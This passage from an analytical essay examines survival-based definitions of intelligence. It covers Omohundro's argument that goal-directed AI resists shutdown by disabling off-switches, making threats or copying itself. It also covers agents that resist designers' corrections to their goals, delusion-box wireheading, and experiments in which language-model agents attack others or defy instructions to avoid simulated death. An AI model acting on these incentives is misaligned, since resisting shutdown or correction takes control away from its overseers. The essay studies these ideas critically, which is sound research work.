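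Loading the largest of these models would take 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 40 million times as much as Apple. If chip performance doubled every 18 months, developers could train models of the three sizes after roughly 30, 40 and 70 years. Zhan and colleagues call the projection optimistic, because on several tasks the largest models already fell below the straight line.

The estimate depends on very little data. The fit for the decay rate used only counts between 10 and 100, because the points became scattered above 100. But much higher counts determine whether the average and variance are finite. The required size is also extremely sensitive to how fast the decay rate rises with model size. If a model with 10¹¹ parameters had a decay rate of 1.5, and every tenfold increase in size raised the rate by 4.7 per cent, the rate would reach 3 at about 10²⁶ parameters. If the increase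 were 6 per cent, it would reach 3 at about 10²³, a thousandth of that size.

Since then, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than a 30-year wait would suggest. In July 2025, five months after the projection, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the world's best secondary-school students. Each system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Model size alone cannot explain this progress, because by Zhan and colleagues' method, loading a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would take 50 million H100s.

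These scores show that the projection is a poor guide to when AI will be able to solve hard problems. They don't directly refute the projection, because solving a problem is different from ranking the words of a reference solution.

### Whose survival the game measures

Despite its name, the Survival Game never makes the system's own survival the goal. The tester chooses the task and the reference answer, and nothing happens to an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog. Even in the original story, the species survives, but every member that answers wrongly dies.

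The Survival Game is also unsuitable for a single agent in a fatal environment. If the first error is fatal, only accuracy on the first attempt matters, and that has no effect on the game's three levels. The game is better understood as a measure of search, for settings such as drug design or theorem proving where failures use up resources but the searcher can try again.

### The bacteria

Legg and Hutter's remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth applies to Bruiger's definition. Under good conditions, some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so one cell could have about a billion descendants in ten hours. Bacteria have also outlasted most of the species that lived alongside them.

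Machines could also be good at surviving without being highly intelligent. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) warns that artificial agents able to seek energy and reproduce could become invasive "well below superintelligent levels". A simple program that copies itself across the internet might be harder to eliminate than a more intelligent one that runs in a single data centre.

One reply is to count only what an individual learns during its lifetime. When bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, each cell learns very little. Most of the change comes from susceptible cells dying and resistant ones spreading. Wang uses the same restriction to exclude natural selection from his definition. But Albus does not require learning, and Bruiger counts instincts as intelligent, so both would have to give up part of their views to accept this restriction.

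Another reply is to count only novel threats, those that neither the system's ancestors nor its designers prepared it for. This excludes instincts and robots that follow a ready-made list of precautions. It also excludes survival through toughness alone, if the score compares the agent with one in the same body that does nothing. If a passive robot survives a day in a burning building 10 per cent of the time and an active one 60 per cent, the difference is due to what the active robot does. In a safe warehouse, the passive robot nearly always survives, so the active one can show little intelligence by this measure.

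Together, these replies answer the objection about bacteria. They also considerably change the definition, which now depends mostly on learning and novelty.

### The banknotes

In Legg and Hutter's banknote game, saying yes earns a player money until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A reasonable player says yes in that round, while a dull player who hasn't noticed that yes earns money may say no and survive. If intelligence is the ability to survive, the dull player who survives is more intelligent than the reasonable one.

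If only survival counts, averaging over many environments, as Legg and Hutter do with reward, doesn't help in the game as they describe it. There could just as easily be a questioner who shoots anyone who says no. Money has no effect on whether the player lives, so noticing how to earn it brings no advantage.

The reply works if the reward helps the player stay alive. Suppose the notes are replaced with meals, the player needs at least ten of the twenty to survive, and one questioner in a hundred shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who notices the pattern and always says yes survives 99 per cent of the time, while one who answers at random survives only about 58 per cent of the time. Reasoning well is therefore a much better policy overall, even though it gets the player killed in the one bad case.

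Averaging across environments requires an evaluator to decide how common the shooters are and which other dangers to include, although the survival view was supposed to need no evaluator. For an animal, the evaluator could use the dangers its species actually meets. But a machine might work in a warehouse, in a war zone or on another planet, so the choice of environments can determine the ranking, just as the choice of reference machine can with universal intelligence.

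### The agent that sacrifices itself

Suppose two rescue robots are outside a burning building. One stays outside and survives. The other works out how the fire will spread, finds a route to three people and gets them out, even though it predicts that the heat will destroy it before it can leave. The second robot has clearly shown more intelligence, but a definition based on survival ranks it lower.

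Averaging over many environments doesn't remove this problem, because sacrificing itself might be the robot's best way to achieve its goal in every such fire. A supporter of the definition could instead count the survival of others. Bruiger says that an organism acts for its own well-being "or that of its kind", and Albus's goal of gene propagation covers a parent that dies for its young. But the people in the building are not the robot's kind. If their survival counts because the robot's designers value it, then survival is just another goal that designers supply.

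It is also unclear what survival means for a program. If the rescue robot's software has a backup elsewhere, the fire may destroy its body but only an afternoon's memories. Whether the robot has survived depends on whether the definition applies to its body, its program or its memories.

The best reply is that intelligence is the *ability* to survive, and an agent can have this ability without using it. The second robot could have stayed outside. To test for the ability, an examiner would tell the robot to stay alive and expose it to a range of dangers. This answers the objection, but it makes survival a task set by the examiner, which the robot could perform without caring about its own survival.

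### What remains of the survival view

Survival itself adds little to a definition that already counts learning, novel threats and many environments. Suppose a robot has to get a fragile parcel through a minefield, and only the parcel has to arrive intact. The robot needs the same caution and much the same understanding of mines as one that has to protect itself. An examiner could measure the ability just as well by checking whether the parcel arrives intact, so the robot's own survival isn't essential to the concept.

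The survival view is right that a definition of intelligence should include fatal environments. Many tests let a system make mistakes and try again, so they reveal little about how it would behave when a single error is final. Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments where a wrong action can end all further reward, but it gives them no special weight. People who want to use machines in surgery, aviation or space have good reason to give these environments more weight.

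Adversarial environments should be considered separately, because skill against a passive danger may not carry over to an opponent that learns. Requiring a system to survive either one does not make survival its final goal, since a system with almost any other long-term goal will often need to stay in working order to achieve it.

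## When an agent with another goal preserves itself

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, used the example of a robot built only to play chess to explain why a system would protect itself even if nobody gave it that goal. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games. So if it chooses its actions by their effect on how many games it wins, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

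The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It expects its goal to fare worse if it stops working.
3. It knows of something it can do to make a shutdown less likely.
4. It expects the benefit of doing this to outweigh the cost, both measured by its goal.

The agent will therefore try to prevent the shutdown. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow. Guarding the plug would remove the danger but take up time in which it could have won 20 games. It can expect 980 wins if it guards the plug and 950 if it doesn't. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1 per cent, it could expect 990 wins without guarding the plug, so it would do better to keep playing.

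The argument isn't specific to chess. *The shutdown problem* observes that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, and that a capable agent might do so by disabling its off-switch, making threats or copying itself to new servers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the logic to his friends, yet very smart people still dispute it. The logic is simple, but many systems don't meet all its premises, so the conclusion doesn't hold for them.

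### Exceptions to the argument

An ordinary chess program does nothing to prevent people from switching it off, however well it plays, because it searches only through positions on the board, and those positions don't represent its power supply.

Other agents understand that they could stop working, but stopping would do little harm to their goals. A robot with a single parcel to deliver has no reason to keep running once the parcel arrives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AI systems with the same goal, the weaker of which may decide to destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. A system whose goal was to use as few resources as possible might also prefer to be off.

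Some systems may not have a stable goal to serve. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines several possible weaknesses in the theory, including one based on the messiness of human motivation. Someone may want to write a novel, see more of their children and get fit without ever ranking these aims. An AI system with similar motives might protect itself only some of the time, and the theory wouldn't predict when.

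The argument also leaves open what the agent will preserve. The chess robot needs something to go on winning games, but that needn't be the same machine, and Omohundro expects such a robot to try to copy itself onto other computers. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calculates how much copies can help. A single hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year is certain to fail eventually. If the owner adds one drive every year and uses the working drives to restore any that fail, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. This assumes that the drives fail independently, and any constant yearly risk of losing all the drives at once reduces the chance to zero. A robot with copies in several cities would have much less reason to prevent any one machine from being switched off.

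These exceptions are a reason to treat survival as an instrumental goal. Omohundro's argument explains why a robot that would sacrifice itself to save three people from a fire still avoids danger most of the time.

### Whether the agent keeps its goal

A robot that can rewrite its own program could also give itself an easier goal. Omohundro thinks almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is true.

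In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating such a choice. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that modifying itself will not change how it acts. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but takes into account that a modified successor will act differently.

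In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. To add some numbers, suppose the agent scores an average of 0.5 per move by playing well, while a successor satisfied with anything would play carelessly and score 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant score per move adds up to ten times that score.

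| Agent | Value if it leaves its goal alone | Value if it types the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will make only harmless changes to itself, as judged by its original utility function. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, while the hedonistic agent has a reason to change its utility function. In the worst case, the hedonistic agent then cares only about staying switched on to enjoy its new utility. They add that it might equally not mind being shut down, depending on details they don't pursue.

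Whether an agent keeps its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates the future, and high intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will. Keeping the goal is also unwelcome if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also remove parts of its program that make it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

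The realistic agent has to predict what a modified version of itself would do, which is difficult when that version is at least as complex as the agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that approve a change only after proving it safe. If the agent's method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the method becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while a method that is too weak keeps the agent from approving even obviously good ones.

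Eubanks argues that nobody can solve the prediction problem in general. He imagines an intelligent robot that has a rule against destroying itself but can rewrite all its rules. To make sure the robot never drops that rule, someone would have to trace every change that circumstances might lead it to make, then every change that could follow from those. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Eubanks concludes that none can tell, for every self-modifying robot, whether it will eventually destroy itself.

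This does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular robot is safe, as Eubanks acknowledges. He quotes a researcher who hopes for tools that work on 99.9 per cent of the programs people write. Eubanks also wants to lower the estimate of every such robot's chances of survival by the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. This is unconvincing because engineers don't choose programs at random.

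### The delusion box

An agent can leave its goal unchanged and still tamper with the evidence about whether it has achieved that goal. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by placing a "delusion box" between the environment and an agent modelled on AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which can alter observations before they reach the agent. The box represents any way a real machine might interfere with its own sensors or the hardware that delivers its reward.

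They ask what four kinds of agent would do once they had learned that such a box probably exists.

The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability that the box exists and r is the average reward available without using it, then trying the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), because in a world without a box the agent might earn the full reward of 1 from the environment. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67 per cent when the average reward is 0.5.

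The *goal-seeking* agent tries to bring about a particular series of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the box could produce the right observations in three steps, while achieving the goal in the world would take ten. Success is then worth 1/8 with the box and 1/1,024 without it, so the agent will use the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of existing.

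The *prediction-seeking* agent earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It makes errors in the real world, which is complicated, so it has the box produce something simple, such as an endless string of zeros. It can then predict perfectly without learning anything. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of intelligence if the system can choose its own data.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Observations it has written for itself don't rule out any, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect that a version that has to learn the environment would behave similarly.

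These results conflict with Omohundro's claim that almost all systems will protect the mechanisms that measure their utility. The claim holds for an agent that cares about the state of the world, because false readings would lead it to act wrongly, but an agent that cares only about the readings has no such reason to protect those mechanisms. Everitt and colleagues point out that their own theorem has the same gap, since an agent may keep its utility function but alter the information that goes into it.

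Ring and Orseau suggest that knowledge-seeking agents may be the best basis for general AI. But most people want a machine to do something for them, and an agent that values only information has no reason to deliver a parcel unless it can learn something by doing so. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. This allows a wider choice of goals, but the model has to be accurate. A person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself, and an agent with a wrong model could destroy itself by a similar mistake.

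### When the agent's program can change

So far, the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can happen to them while they receive its output. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) drops this assumption by letting an agent rewrite its own program. The agent can then "die" by turning itself into something that no longer pursues the agent's utility.

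LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward if it first makes itself unable to take any action but a default one. A reward-maximiser that now earns 0.5 a step should accept an offer of 0.9 a step for ever. If it has misunderstood the offer, it loses heavily, because it can no longer do anything about the result. But when the offer is genuine, giving up its abilities is the best way to serve its goal.

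In the delusion box paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simple case, the environment can replace a reward-seeking agent's program only with a "simpleton" that makes the box show a reward of 0. The agent gets the maximum reward from the box while its program is intact and 0 if it becomes the simpleton. Its utility then depends on the same thing as the survival agent's, so the best possible versions of the two behave identically.

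Survival thus becomes the reward-seeker's aim, because the box has satisfied everything else it wanted. The prediction-seeking agent also tries to survive, but it has to look at the world to avoid threats, and every look risks a wrong prediction. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then turn to the box. If pursuing the goal in the world is dangerous, the box becomes even more attractive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, since it can't learn if it stops working, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

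Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and the comparison with the survival agent covers only the simple case. The results are still enough to show that self-preservation can take over an agent's behaviour even when it is only a means to another goal.

They also found a weakness in survival as a final goal. Suppose an environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never take that action again, even if the danger has passed and the action would now lead to something useful. A survival agent has a reason to learn about threats, but only as far as it safely can. This counts against the hope that a need to survive would produce broad intelligence by itself.

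### Death as missing probability

In Ring and Orseau's model, something remains after the agent dies, even if it is only a simpleton. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead describes death as the end of the interaction, after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

Martin and colleagues noticed that AIXI's mathematics already allows for the agent's death. Some of the programs that AIXI treats as hypotheses may get stuck and never produce the next percept. Under such a hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies at that step.

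Missing probability adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore values dying exactly as much as entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. The agent doesn't need a concept of death to act on that value.

Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Take an agent that can expect 0.4 a step for ten steps, or can die now. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does. But death stays at 0 unless the designer gives it a reward of its own:

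| Rewards | Ten more steps of life | Death now | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 a step | 4 | 0 | Life |
| 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 a step | −6 | 0 | Death |
| −0.6 a step, with death set to −1 a step | −6 | −10 | Life |

The theorems cover an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action that leads to certain death. The agent avoids that action if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, but chooses it if all rewards are negative.

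Legg and Hutter use rewards between 0 and 1 in universal intelligence, so nothing can be worse than death, and an agent with a high score will avoid fatal mistakes. Its desire to live comes from the choice of reward scale rather than from intelligence itself. If the rewards were between −1 and 0, the highest-scoring agent would end the interaction as soon as it could, even with the same ability to learn and plan.

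Even with positive rewards, the incentive to survive can be tiny, because the definition also limits the total reward in any environment to 1. In the version of the coin game that pays 2^(−k) dollars in round k, the most an agent can still win after ten rounds is less than a tenth of a cent. By then it has almost no reason to avoid death, though it is as capable as before.

Martin and colleagues found that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, even if the danger is real. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one involves a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it reduces the weight of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 per cent to about 11, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. If that hypothesis is true, AIXI can never correct its mistake, because only its own death would show that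 the safe hypothesis was wrong. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They concede that an agent looking for a way to die is also dangerous, and warn that AIXI is incomputable and that the agents people build may behave differently.

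### Language models in a world with limited food

Large language models are harder to fit into this theory, because their developers train them mainly to predict text and nobody writes down a utility function for their lifetimes. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests how they behave in a simulated world where they can die. The world is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid.

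Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid and sees only the area around it. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy to others, reproduce for 150 units, or kill another agent and take its energy. At each step, the model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and writes its thoughts and next action. The instructions explain the rules but don't tell it to survive.

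Masumori and Ikegami used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in versions released between October 2024 and May 2025. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the results may not apply to current systems.

In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

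In another, the instructions told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In the lethal condition, they added that it had to cross a poisoned area and would die soon after stepping on it. The control condition had a safe path. Masumori and Ikegami report how often each model complied:

| Model | Lethal zone | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 50% |
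| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 100% |

The models with full compliance may not always have collected the treasure. In the lethal condition they advanced about 6.7 steps north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so many of them probably followed the instruction and died on the way.

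Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, a fall from 100 to 33 per cent in a single model is a difference of four trials and could be luck. Across all eight models, compliance would have fallen from 45 trials out of 48 to 31, which is hard to explain by chance, so danger clearly affected some of the models.

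The paper's claim that larger models behave more aggressively does not hold for all the models tested. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the treasure task, three of the larger models were the most willing to enter the poison.

### A goal, an imitation or an effect of the prompt

Masumori and Ikegami call the behaviour evidence of "genuine survival instincts". Omohundro's argument doesn't account for it very well. In the two-agent trials, the models had no task for which staying alive would be useful. In the treasure task, an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to avoid the poison, because staying out meant certain failure. When a model refused to enter it, something other than its stated task must have influenced it.

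Masumori and Ikegami counted sideways moves near the poison as hesitation, but GPT-4o may have been searching for a safe route, which would involve the same moves. It made about 11 of them on average, which left few of the 20 allowed steps for reaching the treasure.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks without the sentence may reflect a real instinct. But with six trials, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the drop is real, it fits at least as well with a model that writes whatever suits the scene. Yudkowsky's test is that attributing a preference to a system should shorten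 the description of what it does, but "GPT-4o wants to survive" would need an exception for prompts that mention a game.

The rest of the prompt was not neutral either. Masumori and Ikegami told the models that they could "die", listed their age as "steps survived", named their descendants and asked for their thoughts and feelings. They saw similar behaviour with milder words for killing, so a single word is less likely to be responsible, but these prompts still presented the models as living creatures.

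Their own explanation is that models learn to reason about survival by predicting human text, which is full of such reasoning. This is plausible and would explain why some models shared their last energy while others attacked, since people write about both. But learning a pattern from human text doesn't rule out having a goal. If a model protected itself under many different descriptions, and found new means when the usual ones failed, we would have as good a reason to attribute a survival goal to it as we have to attribute goals to most machines.

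Further experiments could separate the explanations. In one, the agent could deliver the treasure but would die immediately afterwards. An agent that protects itself only for the sake of the task should accept this, while one with survival as a final goal should hesitate. The experimenter could then repeat the trial with the same rules but replace "death" with the end of a process and "energy" with a counter. If the hesitation disappeared, the model had probably been responding to the story. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time, even with the word "die" in the prompt, so the treasure task provides no evidence that these three have a survival goal strong enough to override an instruction.

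## Where the goal comes from, and whether intelligence depends on it

It is hard to say whether GPT-4o wanted to survive in the treasure task without knowing what it takes for a system to want something. Most of the definitions refer to goals, but few explain what having one involves. They also differ on whether high intelligence is compatible with any goal, or whether it would lead a system towards some goals and away from others.

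### Goals as an observer sees them

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defines intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength and money, so Muehlhauser's ten-billion-dollar gift is not a counterexample to this definition. McCarthy thinks that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. He concedes that nobody can yet define intelligence without reference to humans, because researchers don't know in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent.

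Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, noticed that McCarthy had not said what a goal is. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 post in which Sutton asks how anyone can know that a system has a goal, and whether a thermostat has one. Sutton answers that a system seeks a goal if its outcomes are a more useful way to understand it than its mechanisms. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom having a goal depends on the "stance" an observer takes towards a system. An observer who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance predicts what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them.

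Someone who lives in a house can treat its thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, and can predict that the heating will run longer if a window is open. A technician repairing the thermostat gets little help from knowing its goal and has to trace the wiring. On Sutton's view, both are right. The thermostat has a goal for the resident, and by McCarthy's definition it presumably also has a very small amount of intelligence.

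One objection is that goals then depend on what the observer doesn't know. Someone who could calculate the path of every electron in a chess computer would never need to mention that it was trying to win. But they would overlook a real regularity, which is that the program would also win on different hardware or against a different opening. An observer also can't attribute goals freely. If we say that a stone rolling downhill wants to reach the valley, we will wrongly expect it to go round a log in its path.

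It is harder to tell exactly which goal a system has. Suppose someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat. The sensor reads 25 degrees, so the heating stays off while the room cools to 12. Until then, "keep the room at 20" had described the thermostat's behavior well, but "keep the sensor at 20" describes it both with and without the lamp. An observer who had seen only ordinary days could not have told the two goals apart. Ring and Orseau's delusion box depends on the same difference between the world and an agent's readings of it.

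### Goals inside the system

A stricter view is that a goal must be represented inside the system. McCarthy describes logical AI, a branch of research in which a program's goals are sentences in a mathematical language. The program infers what to do from these goals and facts about the world.

Storing a goal as a sentence is not enough, however. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may not really have a set of motivations unless they are "functionally integrated" with the way it makes decisions. A file containing the words "win at chess" isn't a goal if no part of the program reads it. The thermostat does well by this standard because its dial setting determines when the heating comes on. Legg and Hutter's simple learner does worse because its table records how much reward each action has produced, but nothing in it describes what the rewards were for.

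Others require that the goal matter to the system. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, because it has no needs and is no worse off if the room is cold. Bruiger and Chen both hold versions of this view, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

| What having a goal requires | Thermostat | Simple learner | Hungry rat |
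|---|---|---|---|
| An observer finds it useful to say so | Yes, for the resident | Yes | Yes |
| The system represents the goal and uses it to decide | Yes, in the dial setting | No | Probably |
| Success matters to the system | No | No | Yes |

The observer's view is usually enough for measuring intelligence. An examiner needs a standard of success and a system that acts as if it were trying to meet it. People who want to predict how a system will act in an unfamiliar situation have good reason to look inside it, as the lamp shows. Whether anything matters to the system is important for other reasons, such as how people ought to treat it, but two machines could differ in this respect and still solve the same problems equally well.

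### Whether every goal can be a reward

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" in two ways. The word can mean an accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon, or collecting as much reward as possible. Sutton's reward hypothesis connects the two by stating that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

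*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) observes that the reward hypothesis and McCarthy's definition together imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

In one sense the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is to follow a particular rule that fixes an action for each situation, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. But a designer who can do this already knows what the agent should do in every situation, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

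Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis on more interesting tasks. They imagine a designer, Alice, who conveys a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing his rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. The rewards must be Markov, which means that they depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

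Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. A smaller version shows why this is impossible. Suppose a robot passes junction A and then junction B, whichever way it turns, and should turn the same way at both. Alice can set four rewards, for left and right at each junction. The value of a route is the sum of two of them, so

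value(left, left) + value(right, right) = value(left, right) + value(right, left)

because each side adds up the same four rewards. If Alice makes the two consistent routes worth 10 each, the two mixed routes are worth 20 between them, and at least one of them must be worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards makes both consistent routes better than both mixed ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason: if two policies are both optimal, any mixture of their actions must be optimal too. The same argument rules out a reward for which the only best policy is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

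Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in.

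The junction problem disappears if the robot's state at B includes the way it turned at A, since Alice can then reward it for repeating the turn. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine, which tracks what has happened so far, can express this kind of ranking. A form of logic for statements about time can also express it, but in a world without chance it can sort fixed policies only into two groups, so it cannot rank them as good, better and best. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the problem because their environments are arbitrary programs, which can store earlier turns and base rewards on them.

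### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible history. The preferences must meet five conditions:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
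3. *Independence.* The preference between two prospects stays the same when each is combined with the same chance of a third.
4. *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step.

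The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a utility function exists. A designer could then pay the agent whatever each step adds to the utility, but calculating this might require the entire history. With the fifth condition, a reward r for the latest step is enough, and the utility u satisfies

u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(future)

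The theorem works in both directions, so no such reward exists for a goal that breaks any of the conditions. The junction task breaks the fifth because left is better at B after a left turn at A, but right is better after a right turn. Under the fifth condition, if γ cannot be negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference but not reverse it.

Goals with a limit can break independence. This is more serious because no amount of memory can fix it. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided the expected number of traffic fines is at most one a day. The company can also have a quiet day, with 6 parcels and no fines.

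| Plan | Expected parcels | Expected fines | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Rushed day | 14 | 2 | No |
| Coin toss between a normal and a quiet day | 8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between a rushed and a quiet day | 10 | 1 | Yes |

The company prefers a normal day to a rushed one. But when each is combined with an even chance of a quiet day, it prefers the combination with the rushed day. Subtracting a penalty for each fine doesn't reproduce this pattern. If a fine counts as 5 lost parcels, the normal day scores 5 and the rushed day 4, while the combinations score 5.5 and 5, so the normal day is better in both cases.

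Completeness is also debatable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider impossible to compare. Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who expresses a goal as a reward rules out values that cannot be compared or measured on one scale, and should know this.

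The reward hypothesis is true of goals that meet the conditions but false of some goals people have, so a definition that uses rewards covers a great many goals but not all. Circular preferences may be confused and need revision, but a limit on fines is a clear instruction that also breaks the conditions. Wang's system, which may hold conflicting goals for a long time, often won't have a consistent set of preferences to convert into a reward.

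Bowling and colleagues prove the theorem for an agent with preferences of its own, then extend it to a designer who has the preferences and sends the agent rewards. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the agent or the designer.

### The orthogonality thesis

If a goal can come from anywhere, perhaps any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, calls this the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

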